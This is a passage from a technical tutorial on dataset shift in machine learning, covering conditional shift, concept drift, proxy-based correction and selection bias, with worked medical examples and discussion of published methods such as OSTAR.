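| the scan (conditional shift) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.289 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

All three explanations fit the data exactly, and a million more unlabelled scans would only confirm the 35 per cent without showing which explanation is right. Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when the data can't determine it in this way. The regularity conditions of Wu and colleagues fail here, because different parameter values produce the same distribution of features. The choice of explanation matters most for patients without the sign. A hospital that assumes label shift would tell them their risk is 5 per cent, when it could be 31 per cent.

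A few labelled cases from the target population can help distinguish types of shift that look the same in unlabelled data, however much of it there is. Diagnosing about 30 patients without the sign would usually be enough to distinguish a risk of 5 per cent from one of 31 per cent, but distinguishing 80 from 86 per cent among patients with the sign would take several hundred. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2023) develops a formal test of whether an assumed type of shift holds, which can be used when some fully labelled target data exist.

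Without labels, the engineer has to restrict how P(X | Y) may change. One way is to specify which changes are plausible, as *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) does with a prior distribution on the parameters that vary between environments. If experience with scanners makes a fall in sensitivity to 0.6 improbable, the analysis gives more weight to a prevalence near 0.31, and the prediction reflects the remaining uncertainty.

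Another way is to assume that the change takes a particular mathematical form. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, assume that

P_T(x | y) = h(x) P_S(x | y) for every label y,

where h is an unknown function. They motivate this with COVID-19, which changed the symptoms of patients whose disease was already known. When we apply Bayes' rule, h(x) is common to all labels and cancels. The prior correction therefore still holds, and the engineer never has to estimate h. Lang and Liu prove that the target distribution is identifiable if every label occurs in the target and no label's feature distribution is a weighted sum of the others.

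This convenience requires a restrictive assumption, as the scan example shows. The probabilities must add up to one for each label, so 0.9h(1) + 0.1h(0) = 1 for ill patients and 0.1h(1) + 0.9h(0) = 1 for healthy ones. The only solution is h(1) = h(0) = 1, which is ordinary label shift. With richer features the assumption allows more, but it always excludes a scanner that becomes worse at detecting the disease while its results for healthy patients stay the same. Under this assumption, the ratio of the two joint distributions is a function of x times a function of y, which is called factorizable joint shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends EM from classes to general labels, including numerical ones.

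### Shifting and rescaling each class

Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues use a location-scale assumption, which suits continuous measurements. Within each label y, the target features are a shifted and rescaled version of the source features:

X_T = W(y) X_S + B(y).

With several features, each has its own scale and its own shift. The estimation goes as follows:

1. Choose trial values for the scales W(y), the shifts B(y) and the class weights w(y).
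2. Move every source example to W(y)x + B(y), using its known label, and weight it by w(y).
3. Measure how far the distribution of these moved and weighted examples is from that of the unlabelled target features. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of a large family of functions under the two distributions. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the distributions are identical.
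4. Adjust W, B and w until the discrepancy is as small as possible, then train a classifier on the moved and weighted source data.

Suppose a scanner's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 10 for ill ones. In the target, 70 per cent of readings cluster around 2 and 30 per cent around 12. The natural explanation is that the new scanner adds 2 to every reading and the prevalence is 0.3. But the location-scale assumption also allows the healthy readings to have moved up by 12 and the ill ones down by 8, with a prevalence of 0.7. Both explanations give a discrepancy of zero, but they assign every patient opposite diagnoses.

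The method therefore also requires a form of linear independence, which ensures that moving and rescaling one class cannot imitate another. Two bell curves violate this condition. If ill patients' readings had a long tail to the right, no shift or stretch of the healthy bell curve would reproduce their shape, and only the natural explanation would fit. Knowing that the scanner adds the same amount to every reading would also settle the question in this example, because the opposite solution needs a different shift for each label.

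A common transformation is not always enough, though. In *Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations*, Vega and Greiner (2022) study environments that have the same P(Y) and differ by an affine transformation, which can rotate, stretch, reflect and shift the features. They find that unlabelled data cannot identify an arbitrary affine transformation, but that a few target labels ease the problem. For instance, if half the patients are ill in both hospitals, replacing each reading x by 10 − x can swap the two groups' distributions and leave the overall distribution unchanged. Their method improved accuracy by up to 48 per cent on simulated data and tasks with two handwritten digits.

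Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues report successful tests on synthetic and real data, but their method estimates a separate transformation for each class from the raw features, which is impractical with many features and many classes. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (2016), Gong, Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to learned features instead.

### OSTAR: the smallest movement that fits

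In the scanner example, the natural explanation moves the readings much less than the opposite one does. *Mapping Conditional Distributions for Domain Adaptation under Generalized Target Shift* (Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2021) builds this preference for smaller movement into a method called OSTAR (Optimal Sample Transformation and Reweight). OSTAR uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

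OSTAR first trains a neural network on the source until it classifies every training example correctly. The network's encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation, then stays fixed. A second network φ moves the source representations, and a vector of class shares weights them. Among all combinations that reproduce the target's overall distribution of representations, OSTAR looks for the one that minimizes

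Σ_y E_source[ ‖φ(r) − r‖² | Y = y ],

where r is a representation. For the scanner readings, the natural explanation costs 2² + 2² = 8 and the opposite one 12² + 8² = 208. In practice, training alternates between improving the map and fitting a classifier to the moved and weighted source data. A confusion matrix provides the class shares, and a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another, penalizes any remaining mismatch.

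Kirchmeyer and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, matches each class correctly and recovers the target's class shares, given four assumptions:

- The source classes occupy separate regions of the representation space.
- The map carries each source class as a whole onto a single target class.
- Pairing each source class with its true counterpart gives the smallest total distance of any pairing.
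- No target class is a mixture of other target classes.

The yes-or-no scan violates the first assumption, because ill and healthy patients can both show the sign, so OSTAR cannot resolve the 35 per cent example. The pairing assumption is the hardest to check. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) proposes an earlier transport method with a similar condition, and notes that the condition holds when all the classes move by the same amount. But suppose the new scanner recorded its readings in reverse, with healthy patients around 10 and ill ones around 0. OSTAR would find a perfect fit without moving either class and get nearly every diagnosis wrong.

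Kirchmeyer and colleagues tested OSTAR on four image benchmarks. Digits uses two collections of handwritten digits (USPS and MNIST), VisDA12 goes from synthetic to real images, and Office31 and OfficeHome contain objects in several visual styles. The classes in the original datasets are fairly balanced, so the researchers removed images to make the class shares differ between source and target. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average share of images classified correctly in each class, over ten runs:

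| Dataset | No adaptation | Matching features | Matching with class weights | OSTAR | OSTAR with information maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.1 | 89.5 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 96.7 |
| VisDA12 | 42.5 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 58.8 |
| Office31 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 82.6 |
| OfficeHome | 50.6 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 54.6 | 59.5 |

Plain OSTAR beat the unadapted model on every benchmark, but it did worse than feature matching with estimated class weights, slightly in some cases and clearly in others. The best results came from adding information maximization, which trains the classifier to be confident about each target image while spreading its predictions evenly over the classes, and then adjusts the encoder. An even spread is an odd goal when class shares may have shifted, but it was close to correct in three of the benchmarks, where the researchers had removed images from the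 source and the target classes were still fairly balanced. Adding information maximization to the competing methods helped on VisDA12 and the Office datasets and hurt on Digits, where the researchers had unbalanced the target. OSTAR still did better than the competing methods when both used information maximization. The results are good evidence that the combination works, but weaker evidence that the transport map accounts for the gain.

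In a separate experiment on the digits, including the transport cost improved both the accuracy and the estimated class shares, most of all under large shifts.

### Why matching the features alone goes wrong

A popular approach to domain adaptation trains an encoder, without accounting for class shares, until the source and target representations have the same overall distribution. The aim is for a classifier trained on the source to work on the target, but this cannot fully succeed if the class shares differ.

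Suppose the encoder has made the two distributions identical. Any classifier that uses the representation then predicts "ill" for the same share q of patients in both environments. If the true share is π, at least |q − π| of the predictions must be wrong. With prevalences of 0.1 and 0.5,

error_source + error_target ≥ |q − 0.1| + |q − 0.5| ≥ 0.4.

If the encoder makes the source and target distributions of representations identical, a classifier that makes no mistakes in the source is wrong for at least 40 per cent of target patients. Without matching, predicting "ill" whenever the sign appears is wrong for 10 per cent of patients in each environment, so the two error rates add up to only 20 per cent. To match the distributions, the encoder has to give many ill target patients the same representations as healthy source patients, which removes the information needed to distinguish them. With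 more than two classes, the same argument shows that the source and target error rates add up to at least half the sum of the absolute differences between the class shares.

The benchmarks of Kirchmeyer and colleagues are consistent with this. With the original class shares, matching features raised balanced accuracy on VisDA12 from 48.6 to 57.4. After the researchers unbalanced the source classes, the gain was smaller, from 42.5 to 47.3. Matching still helped on average, which the bound allows, since it limits how good the result can be but doesn't guarantee that it will be worse than no adaptation.

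Weighting the source classes by w(y) before matching gives the source the same class shares as the target, which removes the bound. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) describes generalized label shift, a common version of this approach, which assumes that some representation has the same distribution given the label in every environment. The paper warns of identifiability problems with this version and instead assumes ordinary label shift across several source environments, but allows a fraction of them to violate it arbitrarily.

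*Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues, 2026) documents the same failure in biology. The task was to transfer cell-type labels from cells separated before measurement to cells measured in place in the same tissue. Optimal transport usually gives every source cell the same mass, so a type that makes up 1 per cent of the source can supply only about 1 per cent of the labels, however common it is in the target. One rare type had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.05, meaning that every cell given its label was of that type, but 95 per cent of the type's cells got a different label. The surplus cells mostly got the label of the largest source type, never that of the most similar type, and usually with high confidence.

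Giving each type a mass proportional to its true share of the target raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each type, from 0.322 to 0.623. In practice, those shares are unknown. Estimators that assume label shift reached only 0.417 to 0.505, as expected when the measurement process has also changed. Estimating the shares by a simple vote among each target cell's nearest source neighbours gave 0.556. Even the true shares could reduce recall for types that already had plenty of source cells, in one group by 0.355.

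## Concept shift: the different causes of a changed P(Y | X)

Concept shift is any change in P(Y | X), and it can have several causes. When the label causes the features, label shift and conditional shift produce it. When a feature causes the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, there are four more possible causes, which need different repairs.

Suppose a hospital records which patients get a drug (X = 1) and who recovers (Y = 1), but not whether the illness was mild (U = 1) or severe (U = 0). With the drug, 90 per cent of mild cases and 30 per cent of severe cases recover. If 20 per cent of patients have a mild illness and doctors ignore severity when they prescribe, then

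P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

A year later, the recovery rate among treated patients is 0.66. Any of these events would explain the rise:

- Target-mechanism shift (S → Y): the manufacturer improves the drug, and 60 per cent of severe cases now recover. The rate becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66.
- Hidden-cause shift (S → U → Y): a milder strain spreads, and 60 per cent of patients now have a mild illness. The rate becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, although the mechanism of Y has not changed.
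- A changed mechanism of X, where X and Y share a hidden cause (S → X ← U → Y): in this version, half of all patients have a mild illness in both years, and doctors do consider severity. At first they treat 10 per cent of mild and 40 per cent of severe cases, so 20 per cent of treated patients have a mild illness. Then they start treating 60 per cent of mild cases, which raises that share to 60 per cent.
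- Changed arrows: doctors used to treat half the patients in each group, but now treat 90 per cent of mild and 15 per cent of severe cases. An arrow U → X has appeared, and again 60 per cent of treated patients have a mild illness.

The hospital's records of treated patients look the same in all four cases, but the consequences of giving the drug to everyone differ:

| Cause of the change | Recovery among treated patients | Recovery if every patient got the drug |
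|---|---|---|
| target mechanism | 0.42 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.66 |
| hidden cause | 0.42 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.66 |
| mechanism of X, with a hidden common cause | 0.42 → 0.66 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| new arrow U → X | 0.42 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.42 |

Because X and Y have a hidden common cause, conditioning on the collider X links S to Y, so a change in who gets the drug changes P(Y | X), the probability of recovery given treatment. Without that hidden cause, the change in prescribing would be ordinary covariate shift.

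Recording severity would make the prediction stable in every case except the target-mechanism shift, because the rates of 0.9 and 0.3 stay the same in the other three. The classification depends on which variables the graph includes. In the milder-strain example, U affects only Y, so if we leave U out of the graph, its variation becomes part of the noise in Y's own equation and the same event counts as a target-mechanism shift. Including U shows which extra measurement would make the prediction stable.

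Whether a shift counts as a changed arrow also depends partly on how we draw the graph. If the graph includes U → X from the start, as an arrow that at first has no effect, the new prescribing habit changes only a mechanism. This works unless the arrows from before and after the change together form a cycle.

### A taxonomy of drift

Engineers who work with data streams, where examples arrive one after another, call dataset shift over time "concept drift". Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify it by the part of the SCM that changes:

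- Exogenous drift changes the distribution of a variable without parents. The researchers concentrate on recorded variables of this kind.
- Endogenous drift changes the function that produces a variable from its parents.
- Target drift is endogenous drift in the label itself.
- Confounder drift changes a common cause of a feature and the label.
- Structural drift adds or removes arrows. For example, a new tax may begin to affect the demand for a product that previously depended only on its price.

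They prove two propositions about which conditional distributions stay the same. The first concerns endogenous drift in a variable V other than the label. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same, while the distribution of Y given a cause of V may change. The distribution of Y given an effect of V stays the same if that effect blocks every path between V and Y. The published proof of this last claim establishes only an identity within one environment, but the environment-node test confirms the claim because every path from S to Y runs through V.

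In the second proposition, a confounder C has arrows into X and Y. If only P(C) changes, P(Y | X) may change, but P(Y | do(X), C) does not. In the drug example, the rates of 0.9 and 0.3 stay the same. The average effect P(Y | do(X)) can still change, because it weights those rates by P(C).

If the recorded features include all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects, endogenous drift in any of them leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, as the first proposition implies. The same holds for a change in the distribution of a confounder that is itself a recorded feature. Barboza and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they equate exogenous drift with covariate shift and the other four types with a changed P(Y | X).

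To see what each type of drift does to data, they built a generator called CaDrift and ran it on three hand-drawn causal graphs. Each stream had 20,000 examples and a drift every 2,000, after which the generator returned to the original settings before the next drift. The results are averages over ten streams for each graph and type of drift. The researchers used three measures:

- The maximum mean discrepancy between the features in the current window of 200 examples and those at the start.
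- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, between the predictions of a logistic regression trained on the current window and those of one trained on the original data.
- The accuracy of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from the stream and predicts each example before seeing its label.

| Drift | Feature distribution | Estimated P(Y \| X) | Loss of accuracy |
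|---|---|---|---|
| exogenous | changes | changes | low to moderate |
| endogenous | changes | changes | moderate to high |
| confounder | changes | changes | moderate |
| target | no change | changes | moderate to high |
| structural | varies | varies | varies |

Target drift stands out because it changes the distribution of the predictions but not that of the features. When Barboza and colleagues combined it with another type of drift, the other type's effect on the features remained visible and accuracy usually fell further. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all change both distributions, so these measurements alone aren't enough to distinguish them. The researchers acknowledge that a distinctive pattern does not by itself identify the mechanism that changed.

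In the third graph, some features were effects of the label. Target drift hardly reduced accuracy there, probably because the tree could predict the label from its effects. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed the arrow from the label to one of these effects.

### Why covariate shift seemed to change P(Y | X)

One result doesn't fit the taxonomy. The estimate of P(Y | X) changed under exogenous drift, which should leave P(Y | X) unchanged if it is covariate shift.

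If the classifier uses every recorded feature, the graph rules out a real change in P(Y | X). The only arrow into a drifting variable without parents comes from S, so conditioning on that variable blocks every path from S to Y, even when the graph contains a hidden confounder. The apparent change must therefore come from how the researchers estimated P(Y | X).

Logistic regression can explain this, because it assumes that the log-odds of a label are a linear function of the features and so separates classes with straight boundaries. CaDrift instead divides 50 points, called prototypes, among five classes and gives each example the class of its nearest prototype. With about ten prototypes per class, the true boundaries are irregular, and the best straight approximation depends on where the examples lie.

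A small example shows how large the effect can be. Let X take the values 0, 1 and 2, with shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 before the drift and 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 after it. The label is 1 when X = 1 and 0 otherwise, as if one class had a prototype at 1 and the other had prototypes at 0 and 2. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True P(Y = 1 \| X), before and after | 0 | 1 | 0 |
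| Estimate before the drift | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Estimate after the drift | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The estimate at X = 2 falls from 0.9 to 0.2 although the true probability never changes. This is the same problem as fitting a straight line to Y = X² under covariate shift.

Logistic regression may not be the whole explanation. Each window has only 200 examples, and after a drift few of them may lie near the fixed reference points where the researchers compare predictions, which would also make the estimates there noisier. Repeating the comparison with a more flexible classifier, or with the exact probabilities from the generator, would separate the two effects. The same error may have inflated the measured effect of confounder drift in the second graph, where both confounders are recorded variables without parents.

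### Correcting for a hidden cause with proxies

When a hidden cause changes, an engineer may be able to correct the predictions without target labels. *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders using Observed Concepts and Proxies* (Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a hidden variable U affects every recorded variable and that only the distribution of U differs between source and target. In its example, a model predicts disease from health records at two hospitals whose patients have different incomes.

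With the subscripts S for source and T for target, the corrected prediction is

P_T(y | x) ∝ Σ_u P_S(y | x, u) P_S(u | x) · P_T(u) / P_S(u).

This is the prior correction from label shift, applied to U instead of Y. In the milder-strain example, mild cases get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and severe cases get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.66.

The difficulty is that nobody has recorded U. The method therefore needs two extra variables in the source data. A concept C carries the whole direct influence of the features on the label, as a physician's summary of an infection might. A proxy W, such as the region where a patient lives, depends on U and is independent of the other variables given U. The target data need only contain X. The estimation then works as follows:

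1. For a fixed value of C, tabulate the joint probabilities of X and W in the source. Make a second table that also requires Y = 1.
2. Given U and C, the variables X, W and Y are independent. The second table therefore differs from the first only in that each value u of the hidden cause has an extra factor, P(Y = 1 | C, u).
3. Multiply the inverse of the first table by the second. The eigenvalues of the result are these probabilities, and its eigenvectors give P(W | U). If C were the drug in the example above, the eigenvalues would be 0.9 and 0.3.
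4. Use P(W | U) to solve linear equations for P_S(u | x) and P_S(y | x, u).
5. Find the weights P_T(u)/P_S(u) by comparing how common each x is in the source and the target, then apply the formula.

The method can't determine which eigenvalue belongs to mild cases and which to severe ones, but this doesn't matter because the formula sums over both.

The assumptions are strong. The graph can't contain a direct arrow between X and Y, X and W must each have at least as many categories as U, every value of U in the target must also occur in the source, and the tables must be invertible in the required sense. Invertibility fails if the features are independent of U. For instance, if doctors prescribe a drug regardless of severity, knowing who got it doesn't help determine how many patients have a mild illness. Kusner and colleagues explain why their derivation fails without C or W, but do not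 prove that both are necessary.

The method was tested on simulated data that met these conditions, in which the hidden cause's most common value fell from 55 to 22 per cent of cases. The uncorrected source model had nearly three times the error of the corrected one, or more. With enough data, the corrected model was about as accurate as a model estimated directly from labelled target data.

This version works only with discrete variables. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) adds a latent-variable model for continuous data and reports that it outperforms corrections for covariate shift and label shift. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) adapts without reconstructing U. Its method uses either a concept or several source environments with different distributions of U, and it outperformed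 methods that recover U in the paper's experiments.

### Using an unchanged effect of the label

Even a change in the label's own mechanism can be correctable if the label has an effect whose mechanism stays the same. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, call the property that makes this possible environment-label separation, or EY-separation. It requires that, for some set of features with values x,

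P_e(y | x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x)),

where e is the environment. The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so an engineer can learn it from labelled source data. The function ψ_e changes between environments but doesn't involve the label, so unlabelled target data are enough to estimate it.

Suppose the label has two values, and an effect X₂ has mean g₁(x) when Y = 1 and g₀(x) when Y = 0. If these means are the same everywhere, then

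E_e[X₂ | x] = g₁(x) P_e(Y = 1 | x) + g₀(x) [1 − P_e(Y = 1 | x)],

and solving for the probability gives

P_e(Y = 1 | x) = (E_e[X₂ | x] − g₀(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₀(x)).

Here, ψ_e is the average of X₂ at each x, and ρ_y is the rest of the calculation. The calculation is the prevalence estimate from label shift, made separately for each x. If the disease rate among smokers rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the share of smokers with the sign on their scan rises from 18 to 34 per cent. The formula recovers the new rate as (0.34 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.3.

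Goddard and Xiang prove that EY-separation holds under three conditions:

- The mechanisms of the chosen effects are the same in every environment.
- The features x include all the other direct causes of these effects, and no effects of the label.
- The effects distinguish the labels well enough for the equations to have a unique solution. With L labels, this takes L − 1 effects.

As well as a target-mechanism shift, the method can handle a hidden-cause shift, provided the hidden cause of the label does not also directly cause one of the chosen effects.

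The engineer may not know which effects have stable mechanisms. The algorithm therefore searches combinations of effects and features for a low estimated target error and for relationships that agree across the labelled environments. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and a relationship that agrees across the training environments may still not hold in the target.

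In simulations with two labels and one stable effect, the method was right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for a standard neural network. Stabilized regression, which looks for features with a stable relationship to the label, did no better than guessing because it rarely found any. The simulations were a severe test for the other methods because the parents' influence on the label was positive in training and mostly negative in the target.

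The researchers also used data from a light tunnel, a tabletop optical system with a known causal graph. The task was to predict which of three brightness levels a green light had, using environments restricted to low, medium or high brightness. The neural-network version of their method was the most accurate in each environment. But the experimenters set the brightness directly, so this shift resembles label shift, and the comparison didn't include a label-shift correction.

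### When only new labels will do

If the label has no effects among the recorded features, a change in its mechanism does not change P(X). Barboza and colleagues state this as a corollary, and it explains why target drift did not change the feature distribution in their first two graphs, where the label has no effects. In such cases, one cannot detect the change from unlabelled target data.

No algorithm can get around this. Two possible targets can have the same inputs but opposite binary labels. Any prediction is then right in one target and wrong in the other, so a classifier's two error rates add up to 1, and at least one of them is 50% or higher. Extra features help only if something about their relationship to the label stays fixed. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) makes the related point that the target's joint distribution of features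 and label is not identifiable when P(Y | features) changes and the target has no labels.

An engineer who suspects an arbitrary target-mechanism shift therefore has to collect new labels. Such a shift may come from a change in how people assign labels, which is called annotation shift in medical imaging. The number of labels needed depends on how much can change. If the label probability may differ freely in every group of patients, about 100 labelled cases per group will estimate each probability to within roughly 10 percentage points.

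Fewer labels are enough if the change has a simple form. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) studies linear models in which a hidden confounder disturbs both the features and the label, but only along a few directions. The engineer finds those directions from unlabelled target data, then uses the labelled examples to adjust the model along them.

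## Selection bias: the sample depends on the data

Covariate, label and concept shift can all come from a change in how the data arise, such as a new mix of patients, a new scanner or an improved drug. Selection bias can occur even when the population and every mechanism stay the same, because the people who collect the data are more likely to include some cases than others.

An inclusion variable I equals 1 for the cases in the dataset and 0 for all others. The training data therefore follow P(X, Y | I = 1), while the model will be used on data that follow P(X, Y). In the causal graph, I is an effect, and an arrow X → I means that the features influence whether a case gets into the dataset. Many papers call this variable S, which makes it easy to confuse with the environment node, whose arrows point outwards. Some authors use "selection bias" only for selection that changes P(Y | X), but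 *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any preferential inclusion that makes the included cases differ in distribution from the population.

In a 2017 competition, teams wrote programs to predict from a CT scan whether a person would receive a lung cancer diagnosis within a year. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out that the people scanned had to be smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. In a hospital, the winning program might misclassify signs of another disease as cancer. Testing it on a separately collected dataset might not reveal the problem, because independent studies often recruit in similar ways. For example, if severely ill patients are hard to enrol, they will be scarce in every study.

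### Four ways into the dataset

Bayes' rule shows how selection changes each conditional distribution:

P(y | x, I = 1) = P(y | x) · P(I = 1 | x, y) / P(I = 1 | x),

P(x | y, I = 1) = P(x | y) · P(I = 1 | x, y) / P(I = 1 | y).

If inclusion depends only on X, then P(I = 1 | x, y) equals P(I = 1 | x), so selection doesn't change P(Y | X). If it depends only on Y, selection doesn't change P(X | Y), for the same reason. Random inclusion changes neither conditional distribution, while inclusion that depends on both X and Y generally changes both.

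In the scan example, 1,000 patients include 90 ill and 90 healthy people with the sign, and 10 ill and 810 healthy people without it. Four inclusion rules give the following datasets:

| Inclusion depends on | Rule | Risk with the sign | Risk without it | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a random half of the patients | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| X | everyone with the sign, a tenth of the others | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
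| Y | everyone who is ill, a ninth of the healthy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| X and Y | everyone, except half of the cases where scan and diagnosis disagree | 0.67 | 0.006 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The last rule could come from discarding doubtful cases to clean the data. It makes the scan look more accurate than it is, although the prevalence in the dataset is still exactly 0.1.

Selection by X produces the pattern of covariate shift, and selection by Y produces that of label shift, whichever way the arrow between X and Y points. When a mechanism changes instead, the pattern depends on the arrow's direction. In the scan example, P(Y | X) stayed the same only because of an unlikely combination of a new prevalence and a new scanner. A study that enrols everyone with the sign and 35 per cent of the other patients would show almost exactly the same prevalence, sensitivity and false-positive rate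 without any coincidence.

Selection by Y is common. Medical researchers often recruit fixed numbers of patients and healthy people (a case-control study), and engineers resample their data to balance the classes when one is rare. The rule for Y in the table produces a balanced dataset.

Randomizing X does not prevent this kind of bias. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives the example of a study of job training in which people with higher incomes are more likely to report what they earn. Suppose training raises the chance of a high income from 20 to 40 per cent, and 80 per cent of high earners but only 40 per cent of low earners reply. Among those who reply, 33 per cent of the untrained and 57 per cent of the trained have high incomes, so training appears to raise the chance by 24 percentage points instead of 20.

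In the graph, income is a common effect of training and of everything else that influences earnings, which the model treats as noise. Replying is an effect of income, so looking only at replies means conditioning on a descendant of a collider, which makes training and the noise dependent. The odds ratio doesn't change, because selection by income multiplies everyone's odds of a high income by the same number. Trained people have 2.67 times the odds of untrained people, both in the population and among the replies.

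### How selection creates an association

When inclusion depends on both X and Y, it can create an association between variables that have nothing to do with each other. Let X and Y be two unrelated diseases, each affecting 10 per cent of people, and suppose a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them. Among 1,000 people, 10 have both diseases, 90 have only X, 90 have only Y and 810 have neither. The hospital's records cover the first 190 people, and in those records

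P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 10/100 = 0.1 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 90/90 = 1.

In the population, both probabilities are 0.1. Every hospital patient without X has Y, so the two independent diseases have a correlation of −0.9 in the hospital's records. A classifier that predicts Y exactly when X is absent is right for 95 per cent of the hospital's patients, and for about the same share of any held back for testing. In the population it is right for 18 per cent of people, while a classifier that never predicts Y is right for 90 per cent.

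Importance weights can't correct this dataset because people with neither disease have no chance of being included. The appropriate weight for a case is proportional to 1/P(I = 1 | x, y), so, as Dockès and colleagues note, every kind of case in the population needs some chance of inclusion. If the hospital also admitted a tenth of the people with neither disease, it would have 81 such records. Giving each a weight of 10 would account for all 810 people and bring the probability back to 0.1.

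### Selection through a third variable

Inclusion often depends on something other than the features and the label. Dockès and colleagues simulated the prediction of a tumour's volume Y from a CT image, using a single number X for the image. A contrast agent, which doctors give to make tissue more visible, also affects the image, and M is its dose. The simulation computes X := Y + M + ε, where ε is noise, and compares three ways of selecting the training data:

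- When selection is random, there is no shift.
- When selection depends on the image, for example because researchers discard noisy scans, the distribution of images changes but P(Y | X) does not. The relation that a model learns remains valid.
- When patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, P(Y | X) changes and the learned relation is biased.

The low-dose case follows from the path Y → X ← M → I. The image is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it makes tumour volume and inclusion dependent. An image value of 5 might come from a volume of 4 and a dose of 1, or from a volume of 2 and a dose of 3. A model trained mostly on high doses learns to predict the smaller volume, so its predictions will be too low for patients with low doses. Adding the dose to the features blocks the path, because M is the middle of the fork X ← M → I.

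Removing the influence of the selecting variable, as if it were a confounder, can make predictions less accurate. Dockès and colleagues tested this by predicting who smokes in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their "young" sample took 90 per cent of its members from the youngest fifth of participants and 10 per cent from the oldest fifth, and their "old" sample reversed the shares. Age was one of the recorded features, so this was selection by X. Both a linear and a flexible model did worse when they trained on one sample and predicted on the other. Subtracting the part of each feature that age predicts reduced accuracy for both models in every combination of samples, probably because it also removed information about smoking.

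Selection can also differ between groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, trained models on selected data and tested them on the full population. In one simulation, the selected data included 80 per cent of negative cases from both groups, but 50 per cent of positive cases from one group and only 25 per cent from the other. This multiplies the odds of a positive label by 0.625 in the first group and by 0.3125 in the second. For someone with a true risk of 50 per cent, an ideal model trained on the selected data predicts a risk of 38 per cent in the first group and 24 per cent in the second.

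The model's probabilities are correct for both groups in the selected data, so an audit of that data would find nothing wrong. Tests on the full population showed the miscalibration that the graph predicts. If inclusion depended only on the features or group membership, a model that used both would also give correct probabilities in the full population.

### When the population distribution is recoverable

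Bareinboim and colleagues call the population's P(y | x) recoverable from selected data if any two models that fit the causal graph and produce the same distribution of included data also give the same P(y | x). Without outside data, it is recoverable if and only if X d-separates I from Y. If X does not d-separate them, recovering P(y | x) requires outside data or further assumptions, however many cases the study collects.

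The balanced scan dataset contains 100 ill people, 90 with the sign, and 100 healthy people, 10 with the sign. These numbers fit a population with a prevalence of 0.1 in which researchers selected people by diagnosis, and also a population with a prevalence of 0.5 and no selection. The risk of illness for someone with the sign is 0.5 in the first population and 0.9 in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of models like this to prove that the distribution of Y given X cannot be recovered from the selected data alone when selection depends on Y.

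Adding one variable to a graph can change whether a distribution is recoverable. Suppose age influences both whether people take a treatment X and whether they join the study (I), and the treatment affects recovery Y. Conditioning on X blocks the only path between I and Y, I ← age → X → Y, so P(Y | X) is recoverable. If wealth also influences both treatment and recovery, conditioning on X opens a second path, I ← age → X ← wealth → Y, and P(Y | X) is no longer recoverable.

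Outside data can help when the test fails. For selection by Y, the prevalence in the population is enough, because P(X | Y) is intact and the prior correction for label shift does the rest. For selection through a third variable M, such as the contrast dose, Bareinboim and colleagues give the formula

P(y | x) = Σ_m P(y | x, m, I = 1) P(m | x).

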